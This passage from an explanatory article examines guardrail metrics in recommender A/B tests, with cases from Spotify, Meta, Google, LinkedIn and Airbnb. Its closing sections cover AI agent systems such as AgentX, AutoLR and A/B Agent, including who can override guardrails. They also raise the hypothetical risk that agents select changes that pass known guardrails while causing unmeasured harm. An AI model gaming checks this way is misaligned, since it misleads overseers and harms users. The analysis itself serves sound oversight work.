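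This explanation is plausible but unproven. Epstein and colleagues call for experiments to test it, and they had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. They collected their data in 2024, before X reduced the weight on replies in August 2026, so the mismatch may be smaller now.

Moving away from engagement ranking doesn't always reduce engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to test several alternative rankings. Taken together, they reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X.

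### Surveys and engagement at Meta

Platforms can also check engagement against survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in Facebook's short-video feed that asked users how well a video matched their interests. Meta used the answers to check its existing rules for inferring people's interests. When the rules identified a video as a good match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time.

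Even that overstates how useful the rules were. Meta's accuracy figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were good matches, so random picks would have been right about that often.

Meta trained a model to predict the survey answers and added its predictions to the ranking. When the new model identified a good match, it was right 63.2% of the time. Meta launched the change after an A/B test with over 10 million users, in which high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

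The survey contradicted the old rules about individual videos, but satisfaction and engagement improved together in the live test. Other platforms report similar results. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that a model trained on questionnaire answers increased both satisfaction and watch time in a seven-day test. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model on whether people expected to return for similar videos and found gains in engagement, retention and content quality over 14 days.

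These results are good evidence that engagement metrics miss something users care about, and that a company can often improve both engagement and satisfaction. They are weaker evidence that the two seldom conflict, because companies tend to publish changes they launched, and a change that raised watch time but annoyed users is less likely to appear in a paper.

Training a recommender on a survey also makes the survey less useful as a check, as Goodhart's law would suggest. In Meta's test, the survey was closer to a goal metric than a guardrail. The rise in retention is more independent evidence of a benefit, and a different survey question that the model hadn't trained on would provide further evidence.

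### Which measure revealed what

| Case | What looked good | What revealed the problem | Role of the revealing measure | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify's podcast recommender | Streams, and entropy across all users | Entropy among listeners | Later analysis | None; Spotify launched it |
| Booking.com's similar hotels | Clicks | Conversion | Existing business metric | Not reported |
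| Booking.com's added delay | Nothing; the delay was deliberate | Conversion | Existing business metric | No launch to decide |
| Airbnb's real-time ranking | Backtest score | Live results | Existing business metrics | Airbnb didn't adopt it |
| Twitter's engagement ranking | Time spent | Whether people wanted the political tweets | Outside researchers' question, set in advance | None; it was already live |
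| Facebook's interest rules | The rules' own predictions | Survey answers | Survey before the A/B test | Meta launched a replacement |

None of these measures was a guardrail with a limit set in advance. The travel companies noticed that click or backtest scores were misleading because they already tracked bookings, which are close to what they want. Music and social media companies have no equally good measure of success.

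Adding entropy as a guardrail at Spotify, or a survey question at Twitter, would not have been enough, because average entropy across all Spotify users and the average survey response across all tweets both improved. The harm appeared only among Spotify users who listened and among political tweets on Twitter. The recommenders influenced who listened and which political tweets people saw.

A better guardrail would give every user a meaningful score. Spotify could have measured the entropy of the ten podcasts it recommended to each person, whether or not the person played any. Twitter could have asked a random sample of users in each group about their first ten tweets and counted the political ones they didn't want. Someone who saw no political tweets would correctly score zero.

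## Harms that a standard A/B test misses

A guardrail metric can measure the right thing and still miss a harm because of how a standard A/B test works. The test runs for a few weeks, and users may take longer to react. It compares averages, which may rise while a small subgroup is harmed. It also assumes that what happens in one test group doesn't affect the other, but the two groups may share sellers, creators or training data.

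### Users who change slowly

People who keep seeing poor advertisements gradually click on fewer ads, which Google's researchers call "ads blindness". Good ads have the opposite effect. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute both effects to the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked on, including the pages those ads lead to.

Suppose a search engine shows 10% more ads, and users' willingness to click on each ad eventually falls by 12%. The company ends up with 3.2% fewer clicks (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968). But if half of the fall comes in the first month, and half of what remains in each later month, willingness is down by only 3.3% after two weeks. Clicks are then still 6.4% above the control group's and don't fall below them until about two months into the test.

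A longer test gives users time to change, but it doesn't isolate what they have learned, because the direct effect of the extra ads also varies with the season and with other updates. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways Google measured the learning separately. After the test, Google showed both groups the same ads for a while, so any remaining difference had to come from what users had experienced earlier. To track learning during the test, it also gave the treatment to a new random set of users each day and compared them with users who had received it from the start.

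A study usually took about three months. Partly because of the results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that this benefited both users and the business.

Some recommender changes have even reversed direction over time. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collect several cases, including these:

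| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook switched off some quality rules, such as those against clickbait, for some users | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube gave "trashy" and tabloid-style videos a lower rank | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

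In the notification test, Facebook's analysts suspected that happier users would eventually use the product more, so they kept the test running. Usage slowly rose again over the year, according to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes their account. A guardrail on time spent would have blocked this change and YouTube's after a few weeks. It would probably have allowed the harmful change, the removal of Facebook's quality rules.

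Reversals like these seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues report that most of the 26 experts at a workshop, who came from 15 platforms and four universities, didn't consider them a common problem. In 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. That is reassuring about most changes, but two months is short compared with the Facebook tests. The experts also listed exceptions, including pricing, aggressive charging in games, and changes to content quality, which many new recommenders affect.

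### Holdouts and forecasts

To catch slow harms, a company can keep a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old version for months after it launches the new one. Engineers have to maintain the old version, and the holdout goes without any improvements in the new one. If the new version is worse, everyone else uses it while the company waits for the results. Teams also keep updating the new version, so after a year the comparison may measure the combined effect of a series of changes.

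Some companies keep a group of users out of all their experiments to measure the combined effect of many launches. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used such a group at Facebook for a nine-year study of advertising.

Forecasting long-term effects is faster than measuring them directly, which can require a test of six months or more (*Experiments with Predictive Long Term Guardrail Metrics*, 2022). The ride-hailing company Lyft predicts each user's future retention and revenue from their behaviour during an A/B test, then compares the average predictions for the two groups.

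A forecast relies on a past relationship between early and late behaviour, which a new change can break. Suppose that 50% of an app's users who are active on day 7 are also active on day 60, compared with 20% of those who aren't active on day 7. A team starts sending everyone a notification on day 7, and the share active that day rises from 40% to 50%. The forecast share active on day 60 rises from 32% to 35%. But if the extra visitors only opened the app to clear the notification, the true gain is zero, or possibly negative if the notification annoyed people. Sigerson and colleagues call this "metric gaming", though a team could do it without meaning to.

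Even without such a change, the past relationship may not be causal. People with a lot of free time use an app heavily now and will probably do so next year, but getting someone to use it more this week doesn't give them more free time. In a 21-month test of advertising on the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary user records often misjudged the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong. The confidence interval around a forecast doesn't include this kind of error, so a forecast with a narrow interval can still be wrong.

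Sigerson and colleagues prefer forecasts based on earlier long experiments, but few companies have run enough of these experiments, and a forecast learned from notification tests may fail for a ranking change. The shortage is worst for guardrails because companies usually stop clearly harmful tests early, so their long experiments contain little evidence about how harm develops. Companies can at least check whether a forecast works by running a few long tests of the same kind of change. The experts found that an elaborate forecast often does no better than the short-term version of the metric the company cares about.

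### Losses hidden by an average

Suppose a new recommender increases weekly sessions by 1% for 95% of users and reduces them by 15% for the other 5%. If everyone started with the same number of sessions, the average change is:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × (−15%) = 0.95% − 0.75% = +0.20%

A guardrail on average sessions would pass. If the harmed users had started with a fifth as many sessions as everyone else, their loss would lower the average even less, and the average would rise by 0.83% overall.

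If the team knows which users are at risk, it can set a guardrail for that group. Most big tests would easily detect a 15% loss, even among 5% of users. Choosing the group is harder, because each extra group the team monitors adds another chance of a false alarm, and the users who lose may share no trait that the company records.

The professional network LinkedIn therefore checks whether an experiment makes usage more unequal, without naming any groups. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, use the Atkinson index, which economists developed to compare income distributions:

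A = 1 − (mean of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / (mean of x)

Here x is each user's value on a metric such as sessions. The index is zero if everyone has the same value and rises as the values become more unequal. ε expresses how much the company dislikes inequality. LinkedIn chooses it by asking decision-makers questions such as how many total sessions they would give up to reduce the more active half of users' share of sessions from 95% to 70%. Someone with an ε of 0.5 would accept a fall from 1 million sessions to about 750,000 for that change.

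The index works like a discount on total sessions. If it rises by 0.01, someone with that ε considers the extra inequality about as bad as losing 1% of all sessions.

The next table applies the index to the invented recommender, with ε set to 0.5. Most users start with 10 sessions a week, but the starting point varies for the 5% who end up worse off.

| Sessions of the losing 5% before the change | Change in average sessions | Change in the index |
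|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.83% | +0.0021 |
| 10 | +0.20% | +0.0003 |
| 40 | −1.78% | −0.0117 |

In the first two rows, the index rises by less than the average gain, so a decision-maker with this ε would still launch. In the third row, the index falls because the recommender hurts the heaviest users, which brings them closer to everyone else. The index measures inequality, which isn't the same as harm. It would also stay the same if half of users swapped places with the other half. A company that finds a 15% loss unacceptable for any group it can identify still needs a separate limit for that group.

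LinkedIn uses the index to choose which experiments to review more closely. Each month, a team picks the experiments that most increased or reduced inequality and meets their owners to find out why. In one case, promoting a feature did not harm the rest of the site on average, but engagement became more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled the feature.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues also found that improvements in speed and reliability mostly helped the least engaged members, perhaps because some of them have slow phones or connections. A recommender that slows pages down probably hurts the same people most, which is another reason not to judge loading time by its average.

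A change tested only on active members can make usage more equal among them while widening the gap between them and everyone else. LinkedIn therefore also estimates how a launch would affect inequality across the whole site.

### Effects on the control group

Suppose a town has 100 hotel rooms that always fill up. A travel site gives half of its visitors a better recommender, and they book 55 rooms, leaving 45 for the control group. The test shows a 22% gain in bookings, but the treatment group's gain came from the control group. Launching the recommender to all visitors would not increase total bookings, because the town would still have only 100 rooms.

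Here interference exaggerates the difference between the groups, whereas the loss of video makers whom both groups watch would hide it.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) measured the distortion at Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*. The company charged some hosts higher fees to test how many bookings they would lose. Some guests who would have booked with those hosts presumably booked with hosts in the control group instead, which made the fees appear to reduce bookings more than they did.

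To measure the distortion, the researchers grouped listings into clusters so that those competing for the same guests were mostly together. In 25% of the clusters, they randomly assigned each listing to the higher or lower fee. In the rest, every listing in a cluster got the same fee. Assigning fees by listing gave an estimated loss of 0.345 bookings per listing, while assigning them by cluster gave an estimate 19.76% lower, about 0.28. The true distortion may be larger, since guests can still choose between listings in different clusters.

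The experiment tested fees, so a recommender could cause more or less interference. Assigning whole clusters also greatly reduces statistical power, because a thousand listings in one cluster provide much less information than a thousand assigned separately.

A company can also run a switchback, which switches the whole market between the old and new versions at random times. Everyone has the same version at any moment, so nobody in a treatment group can take a room from someone in a control group. But the service keeps changing for its users, and effects carry over from one period to the next. Airbnb guests often return over days or weeks before they book, so it would be hard to tell which version led to a booking.

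With two-sided assignment, the company randomly assigns both buyers and sellers and applies the change only when a treated buyer meets a treated seller. This loses little precision, but it doesn't work for changes such as a new search algorithm, which ranks all of a buyer's options together.

### Choosing a treatment with ESGuard

Companies sometimes have to choose where to apply a change, as well as whether to launch it. ESGuard, a method from October 2026, is used to choose those places under a guardrail when the effects spill over into other places. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* gives the example of a ride-hailing company that can afford to pay drivers extra in only some parts of a city. The payments attract drivers from neighbouring zones, where people may already wait a long time. The guardrail limits the loss of trips in those underserved zones.

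ESGuard works as follows:

1. In each half-hour slot, the company randomly chooses which zones get the payments and records the trips in every zone.
2. It uses half of the slots to draw up a short list of plans, each a set of zones to pay for.
3. With the other half, it estimates how each plan would change the number of trips in the underserved zones. The estimate for a zone depends on whether that zone gets payments and on what share of its neighbours do.
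4. It calculates a cautious lower bound for each plan's effect on those zones.
5. Among the plans whose bound is within the tolerance, it picks the one with the largest estimated gain in total trips. If none passes with a positive gain, it changes nothing.

The third step is difficult because the records rarely contain exactly the shares of treated neighbours that a plan would produce. ESGuard pools slots with similar shares, fits a line through them, and works out how wrong the line could be if the true relationship bends by no more than a set amount. The lower bound is then:

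lower bound = estimated change − largest error from pooling − allowance for chance

If the company tolerates a loss of 33 trips per slot, a plan with an estimated loss of 10, a pooling error of at most 8 and an allowance of 12 passes, because its lower bound is −30. If the estimate were noisier and the allowance were 20, the bound would be −38 and the plan would fail.

The researchers tested ESGuard in a simulation based on 3.1 million New York trips across 232 zones, 46 of them underserved. The trip records are real, but the researchers chose the effects of the payments. With six months of simulated data and spillovers that hurt only the underserved zones, ESGuard broke the guardrail in 2 of the 3,571 cases where it picked a plan, or 0.06%. A rule that only checked whether the estimated loss was within the tolerance broke it in 16%.

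That safety limited the gains. ESGuard picked no plan in about a quarter of runs, and it achieved only 54% of the gain from always choosing the best safe plan on the list. With one month of data, it picked no plan in 76% of runs. Most of the protection came from the allowance for chance, a standard precaution. Without the new limit on pooling error, violations rose only to 0.7%, and the average gain was about 22% higher.

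ESGuard also depends on knowing how effects spread. When spillovers in the simulation followed the flow of trips instead of reaching only neighbouring zones, 56% of its choices broke the guardrail. An optional check for unexpected spillovers reduced this to 40%. A recommender team would likewise have to know which creators or sellers compete with one another before it could trust the lower bound.

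### Recommenders that learn from each other

Two recommenders in an A/B test usually train on the same pool of user data, so each learns from what the other displayed. Brennan et al. (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

Suppose the current recommender sometimes tries out new videos to learn who likes them, and the new version sticks to proven hits. During the test, the new version benefits from what the current one finds out. After launch, nothing is trying out new videos, and the recommendations get worse. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, the two results are:

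- measured effect = d
- effect of a full launch = d + γ₁ − γ₀

Here d is the difference between the recommenders when both have the same data. γ₀ and γ₁ are the benefits of training on data from the current version and the new version, assuming that data helps both recommenders equally. If d is 2 minutes of viewing a day, γ₀ is 5 and γ₁ is 1, the test measures a gain of 2 minutes, but launching the new version reduces viewing by 2 minutes. A guardrail on viewing time would pass no matter how large the test was.

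Amazon found that a standard A/B test can also miss a benefit. *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments* (Musgrave, Han and Gupta, 2023) describes a test of a search ranker that gave new products more chances to appear. When Amazon randomly assigned users, purchases changed by −0.02%, with an interval from −0.21% to +0.17%. The control group's ranker learned from the same clicks, so it soon promoted the same successful products.

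Amazon then randomly assigned search queries, so that everyone who searched for a given phrase got the same ranker. Little of what one version learned about a phrase now reached the other, and purchases rose by 0.66% (interval 0.28% to 1.03%). By the same reasoning, a test that assigns users could miss the harm from a ranker that tries out fewer new products. But assigning queries misses any effect on what a person searches for next. It is also noisier, since a few popular phrases account for much of the traffic. And it can't be used on a home feed, which has no queries.

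Brennan and colleagues compared other remedies in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated the acceptance rate of recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. Training each recommender only on its own group's data reduced the error, and also dividing the items between the groups usually reduced it further. But both remedies give each recommender less data to learn from, which may hurt one more than the other. Assigning whole clusters of similar users to each recommender avoided this problem, but it removed less of the error and gave wider confidence intervals.

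They also found signs of the bias on a large live recommender. In a test that promoted recent content in a quarter of countries, people in control countries watched more of that content if their tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison between countries, so other causes are possible.

Training each version only on data from its own users is the most direct solution, but it works least well in small tests. If a new recommender gets 5% of users and trains only on their data, it has a nineteenth as much data as the current version. A fairer design compares it with a copy of the current version that serves a separate group of the same size and trains only on that group's data. Neither version then performs as well as it would after launch.

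Newer methods try to keep some of the shared data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) weights each record based on how likely it is to have come from the treatment or control group. The method worked well in simulations, but Brennan and colleagues point out that those probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler filter for a system that chooses ads and bids for space to show them. In a simulation, the new model trained on its own records plus the 22% of the old model's records in which the new model would have picked the same ad. Distortion was measured as the difference between the new model's choices and those of a model that had served all users and trained only on its own data. It was 6.61 when the old and new models shared all their data, 0.80 when they shared none, and 0.51 with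 the filter.

The live test by Oh and colleagues is much less convincing. The filter that came closest to the undistorted model's cost per click compared only the two models' bids, and that kind of filter had made almost no difference in the simulation. The test covered one advertiser for three days, and its confidence intervals were wide enough to overlap. The researchers advise companies to try several filters on their own systems. This requires an undistorted model for comparison, so the new model has to serve everyone for a period.

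An easier check is to see whether the effect changes as more users get the new version. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) recommend testing with an even split of users, then measuring again after launch. At the gaming platform Roblox, a new format for preview images had no significant effect in two tests, but metrics rose after each launch, possibly because creators had redesigned their images to suit it. Zheng and Zhao don't give the size of the gains, and something else may have changed at the same time.

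Keeping a small holdout on the old recommender after launch doesn't remove the problem if the two versions still share training data. The old recommender then learns mostly from what the new one displays. If the new version produces worse data, the holdout gets worse too, and the harm looks smaller than it is.

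## What happens when many changes are tried against the same guardrails

A guardrail test limits the harm from one launch, but a large company may launch hundreds of changes a year and try many more. Losses too small to fail any single test can add up, and the more changes a company tries, the more harmful ones pass by chance. AI agents make both problems more pressing because they can now design, build and test recommender changes much faster than engineers can.

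### Small losses that add up

Twenty launches that each lower a metric by 0.5% lower it by about 9.5% in total, since 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905. Spotify's *Longitudinal guardrails* gives the example of fifty experiments that each add 5 milliseconds of delay, for a total of 250 milliseconds. A test of one change can't reveal the total, because its control group already has the delays from earlier launches.

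Such losses can pass even a well-designed test. In the music service example, the return rate is 40%, the margin is 0.4 percentage points and each group has 185,500 users, which gives a harmless change an 80% chance of passing. A change that really lowers the return rate by 0.2 points, or 0.5% of its value, would pass the non-inferiority test about 34% of the time. This is how the test is meant to work, since the loss is only half the margin. But after twenty launches that each lowered the return rate by 0.5% of its current value, it would be about 36.2%.

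Medical researchers use the term "bio-creep" for what happens when a slightly worse treatment passes its trial and then becomes the standard for judging the next one (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*). *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing non-inferiority margins partly on the older drug's original placebo trials, so that the standard can't decline unnoticed.

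Small effects on the return rate mostly cancel out if launches raise it as often as they lower it. The danger of accumulation is greatest for metrics that launches tend to push in one direction, such as loading time. Retention could be another such metric if a company keeps launching changes that gain clicks by slightly annoying people.

### Variants that pass by luck

Suppose a team tries 100 variants of a recommender. Unknown to the team, 80 have no effect on the return rate and 20 lower it by 0.4 points.

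| | No effect | 0.4-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| Variants tried | 80 | 20 |
| Pass an inferiority test with 100,000 users per group | 76 | 9 |
| Pass a non-inferiority test with 185,500 users per group | 64 | 1 |

About one in ten of the variants that pass the inferiority test is harmful. The team can't easily identify them because their measured falls average only 0.2 points, half the true loss. The average is this small because the harmful variants with larger measured falls failed the test.

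The non-inferiority test does much better here, but a harmful idea can still pass if a team keeps testing it. If the team tests twenty versions one after another, and each truly lowers the metric by 0.4 points, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it tests all twenty at once against a shared control group, the probability is only about one in three, because a control group that scores low by chance makes all the versions look better at once, so they tend to pass together. A version that passes will typically show a measured fall of about 0.07 points.

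Alcain and colleagues call this the "Safe" Winner's Curse. The ordinary winner's curse concerns gains. *Overcoming the winner's curse* explains that a company is more likely to launch a feature when a test overestimates its benefit, so the measured gains of all its launched features add up to too high a total. The guardrail version is harder to notice because nobody has a reason to recheck a guardrail metric that looked flat.

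### Confirmation tests, holdouts and limits on total loss

The simplest way to correct for luck in choosing a variant is to test the chosen one again on fresh data. *Statistical Inference in Two-Stage Online Controlled Experiments with Treatment Selection and Validation* (Deng, Li and Guo, 2014) describes a screening test of several variants followed by a second test of the best one against the control. The second test can include many of the same users if the company randomly assigns them again, because the random errors in the two tests are then almost independent.

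In the example with twenty harmful versions, a confirmation test reduces the probability that one gets through from 64% to about 3%. But a harmless change must also pass twice, which happens only 64% of the time if each test has 80% power. The second test also requires more time and users. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) calls large-scale replication prohibitively expensive and proposes a statistical correction that pulls each estimate towards the typical effect of past changes.

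That correction suits goal metrics better than guardrails. If past effects on the return rate centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the correction shrinks a measured gain of 0.2 points in a test with 100,000 users per group to about 0.03. It shrinks a measured loss of 0.2 points to about 0.03 too, so a harmful variant that already looked safer than it was by chance looks safer still. If past launches lowered the metric on average, the company should pull estimates towards that average instead of zero.

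A company can also use old experiments to check how much harm its launch rule lets through. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) splits each experiment's data, using one part to choose the winner and the other to estimate its effect. The paper does this for gains, but the same split would work for guardrails. If the launched variants look harmless in the data used to choose them but harmful in the rest, the rule is favoring variants that looked harmless by chance.

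None of this stops small, real losses from adding up. To detect them, the company needs to compare today's product with an older version, which it can do by withholding many launches from a holdout group of users. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* puts the usual size at 1% to 5% of users. Spotify has found cases where changes that did well individually had a negative combined effect over several months. One reason is that changes can interfere with each other. For example, a reorganised settings page can make it harder to adjust preferences that a new recommender relies on.

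A holdout of 2% of ten million users would measure the return rate with a standard error of about 0.11 points. The fall from 40% to 36.2% would be easy to detect, and the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a combined loss of 0.28 points. But the holdout wouldn't show which launches caused the loss. It also becomes less useful as the old and current versions diverge. Spotify notes that most companies exempt bug fixes and legal requirements from holdouts.

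According to GrowthBook, which sells experimentation software, Airbnb found that the sum of its test results was twice the total gain measured with a holdout. After a correction for the winner's curse, the sum was still 1.3 times the holdout figure. If this second-hand account is right, luck explained much of the gap, but fading effects or interactions between launches probably mattered too.

A company could also limit the total loss. If it will accept a 2% fall in a metric over a year with twenty launches, each launch can lower the metric by about 0.1%. Enforcing that in each test is rarely practical, because cutting a margin from 0.5% to 0.1% requires 25 times as many users. Spotify's *Inferiority test* instead recommends tracking guardrail metrics across experiments over time. Alcain and colleagues want a central board to decide how much loss is acceptable. The board could watch the holdout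 and, once the loss reaches the year's limit, require teams to recover some of it before they launch another change that might add to it.

### AgentX at Kuaishou

In June 2026, Kuaishou described AgentX, a system of AI agents that proposes changes to the company's recommenders. Over three weeks, three copies of AgentX produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed a review, 100 reached a live test and 10 were good enough to launch.

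Guardrail risks accounted for few of the rejections before live testing. Nearly two-thirds of the rejected ideas were turned down because another experiment or a holdout was already using the settings they needed. Only 1.2%, about three ideas, were rejected for a weak hypothesis, a guardrail risk or a high chance of no effect. Live testing removed most of the changes that looked good in backtests. In a separate study of new models, *AgentX* sent 22 models to live tests, where five did better than the control and two qualified for launch.

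AgentX succeeds mainly by testing more ideas. Each copy ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, but 2.7% of its ideas qualified for launch, against 5.1% of an engineer's. Luck matters most when many changes are tested and few of them work. If 90 of the 100 tested changes had no effect and the system used the usual 5% significance level, about two would have shown a significant gain by chance. The paper reports a cumulative gain of 0.561% in time spent on the app, but gives no holdout result to check it against.

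The guardrails vary by business area. Live streaming, shopping and advertising, for example, each have their own metrics and thresholds, plus a few stability metrics that apply everywhere. The system combines several business objectives into a weighted "exchange score", so a fall in one metric doesn't necessarily count as a breach. There are three levels of response:

- Severe harm blocks the change.
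- Moderate harm sends it to human reviewers, who can make an exception if the gain is large enough.
- The system only monitors metrics on the lowest level.

The monitoring agent's instructions add a stricter rule for tests that run on both of Kuaishou's apps. In those tests, a guardrail breach on either app blocks a decision to keep the change.

In the paper, one change went through two rounds of testing. AgentX first ranked videos higher if people tend to share, save or replay them. User watch time rose by only 0.021%, while the number of active devices fell by 0.023% and several measures of variety fell slightly. The agents identified a possible cause, that the change was also promoting clickbait, so they added a quality threshold and varied the strength of the boost according to how active each user was. In the second test, user watch time rose by 0.071% and the guardrails were stable.

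The redesign addressed a plausible cause of the problem, so it wasn't just a random retry. But it was still a second attempt to pass the same guardrails, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for either round. A new test of the final version would show whether the improvement lasts.

### AutoLR and the KEEP ratchet

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that the games company NetEase uses to improve two feeds in its gaming-community app. Language-model agents propose and code a change, then a conventional program trains the recommender and scores it, mostly with backtests. Several months of records contain 1,586 completed evaluations. The language models cost 3 to 4 yuan per attempt, excluding training the recommender.

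AutoLR gives each protected metric its own tolerance and discards any change that exceeds one of them, however good its main score is. Of the remaining changes, those that beat the current baseline by enough are marked "KEEP", and those with smaller gains are marked "PACK" and saved for later. Engineers choose which candidates go to live A/B tests, and a human review decides on full launches. Nine of these reviews reported gains, but the paper doesn't report how many candidates went to live tests, so readers can't judge how much of those gains comes from selection.

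A KEEP decision also makes the changed recommender the baseline for the next experiment. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can produce a "KEEP ratchet", in which a useless change gets a lucky score and becomes the new baseline, and the next lucky change builds on it. The record then shows steady progress even if the recommender hasn't improved.

AutoLR's optional safeguard, which raised the threshold when scores were noisy, was switched off, so a single run could change the baseline. This happened about 70 times. Zhang and colleagues used a gain of 0.001 as a common reference. In one feed, 4.7% of evaluations reached it, and in the other, 8.5% did.

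Nobody measured how much the scores vary between identical runs, so the records can't show how many of the KEEPs were luck. Suppose the random error in a measured gain has a standard deviation of 0.0006. Changes with no real effect would then show a gain of at least 0.001 about 4.8% of the time, which is roughly the rate of KEEPs in the first feed. Thirty such KEEPs would add up to a measured gain of about 0.037 with no real improvement. If the random error were half as large, luck would explain almost none of the KEEPs.

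The moving baseline weakens the vetoes too. AutoLR measures each protected metric's loss against the current baseline, so every KEEP can lower the metric by the full tolerance, and the next change is then measured from that lower level. With a tolerance of 0.5%, twenty KEEPs in a row could lower a protected metric by 9.5% without a breach. This follows from the published rule, but Zhang and colleagues don't report whether it happened. Comparing protected metrics with a fixed early version would prevent this cumulative loss.

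Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation before a KEEP decision, and not changing the baseline when nobody has measured the noise. They consider wasted experiments the immediate risk, since people still control live tests and launches.

### Five strategies from A/B Agent

*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another system from Kuaishou, which used the results of each live test to design the next. It aimed to increase sales from recommendations in short videos. The guardrails were watch time, live-stream sales, platform-wide sales, and platform-wide orders. The table shows percentage changes from the control group for the system's five successive strategies and one designed by human experts.

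| Strategy | Sales (goal) | Average of four guardrails | Live-stream sales | Platform sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.123 | −0.405 | −1.245 | −0.355 |
| 2 | +2.566 | −0.343 | −1.136 | −0.115 |
| 3 | +2.902 | +0.198 | −0.108 | +0.639 |
| 4 | +3.253 | +0.166 | +0.294 | +0.314 |
| 5 | +4.829 | +0.342 | +0.812 | +0.188 |
| Experts | +2.679 | −0.076 | −0.636 | +0.399 |

All four guardrail metrics rose under the fifth strategy, but platform sales rose less than under the third strategy, and 0.211 points less than under the experts' strategy. The average doesn't show this because live-stream sales account for about two-thirds of its rise.

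In all five tests, every guardrail's confidence interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that the fifth strategy improved any guardrail. They are better evidence that it did little harm, since its intervals rule out losses above about 0.4% on each guardrail. The first strategy's interval for live-stream sales went down to −2.6%. The improvement in live-stream sales between the first and fifth tests is about 2.2 standard errors, so it's probably not all noise, although it is the largest of four such differences.

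The fifth strategy's advantage over the experts' is less certain. It is 2.15 points on the goal metric, with an approximate 95% interval from −1.6 to +5.9. The agent's five rounds took eight days in total, which is too short to detect slow harm.

A/B Agent combines goals and guardrails into a single score:

score = weighted changes in goal metrics − λ × weighted losses on guardrail metrics

The setting λ controls how heavily losses count. Before adding the changes up, the system multiplies each one by a confidence weight between 0 and 1. This makes sense for gains, but a noisy loss then counts for less than a precisely measured one of the same size, so a test that is too small can again make a harmful change look safe.

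### Who may override a guardrail

| System | What happens after a breach | Who can let the change through | Who controls live tests and launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentX | Severe harm blocks it; moderate harm goes to review | Human reviewers, for moderate harm | People create the tests and authorise wider release |
| AutoLR | A program discards the change before any live test | The paper describes no exceptions | Engineers choose the tests; a human review decides on launches |
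| A/B Agent | The score falls, and the agent adjusts or replaces the strategy | The paper names nobody | The agent designs each round; people can stop it for system-level risks |

A/B Agent gives people the narrowest role. They check strategies for technical risks before deployment, but don't change them or judge whether the benefits justify the losses. The agent makes that trade-off using λ and the metric weights, so whoever sets those numbers in effect decides in advance which losses are acceptable.

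AutoLR's agents can't override a veto because a separate program applies it. But the veto covers only backtest results, and people have to judge the harm that appears with live users. AgentX's exceptions are the easiest to abuse because a large measured gain can justify accepting harm, and the largest measured gains are the most likely to be partly due to luck. Reviewers could reduce that risk by asking for a confirmation test before granting an exception.

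### When agents optimise against known guardrails

Engineers have always known which guardrails their changes had to pass, but agents can try many more changes and keep a complete record of what failed. AgentX stores the cause of each failure, including harm to guardrail metrics, and its agents check these records before proposing new changes. For example, if boosting certain videos for occasional users once harmed retention, the agents treat similar ideas as risky.

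This should prevent some repeated mistakes, but it could also steer the agents towards harm that the guardrails don't measure. Suppose one guardrail is the number of complaints, and a company's agents try hundreds of ways to promote clickbait. The versions that survive may be those that show it mainly to people who never complain. This can happen without the agents intending it, because they keep whatever passes. As with other proxies, the more a system selects on the metric, the more of its apparent success can come from the metric's errors.

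How much this matters depends on the guardrail. A good measure of crashes is hard to improve without making the app crash less, so optimising against it mostly does what the company wants. A change can more easily look harmless on complaints, surveys and return visits while making the service worse.

None of the three papers tested whether this happens. They measured how many changes passed and how the chosen metrics moved, but didn't compare those metrics with others that the agents had no access to. A/B Agent's results weakly suggest that it might happen. Jiang and colleagues list clicks and orders separately from the goal and the guardrails. Clicks rose by 0.370% with the fifth strategy, against 0.872% with the experts' strategy, and orders rose by 1.053% against 2.250%. Fitting the strategy too closely to the metrics in the agent's score could produce this pattern, but so could chance,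 as the confidence intervals overlap.

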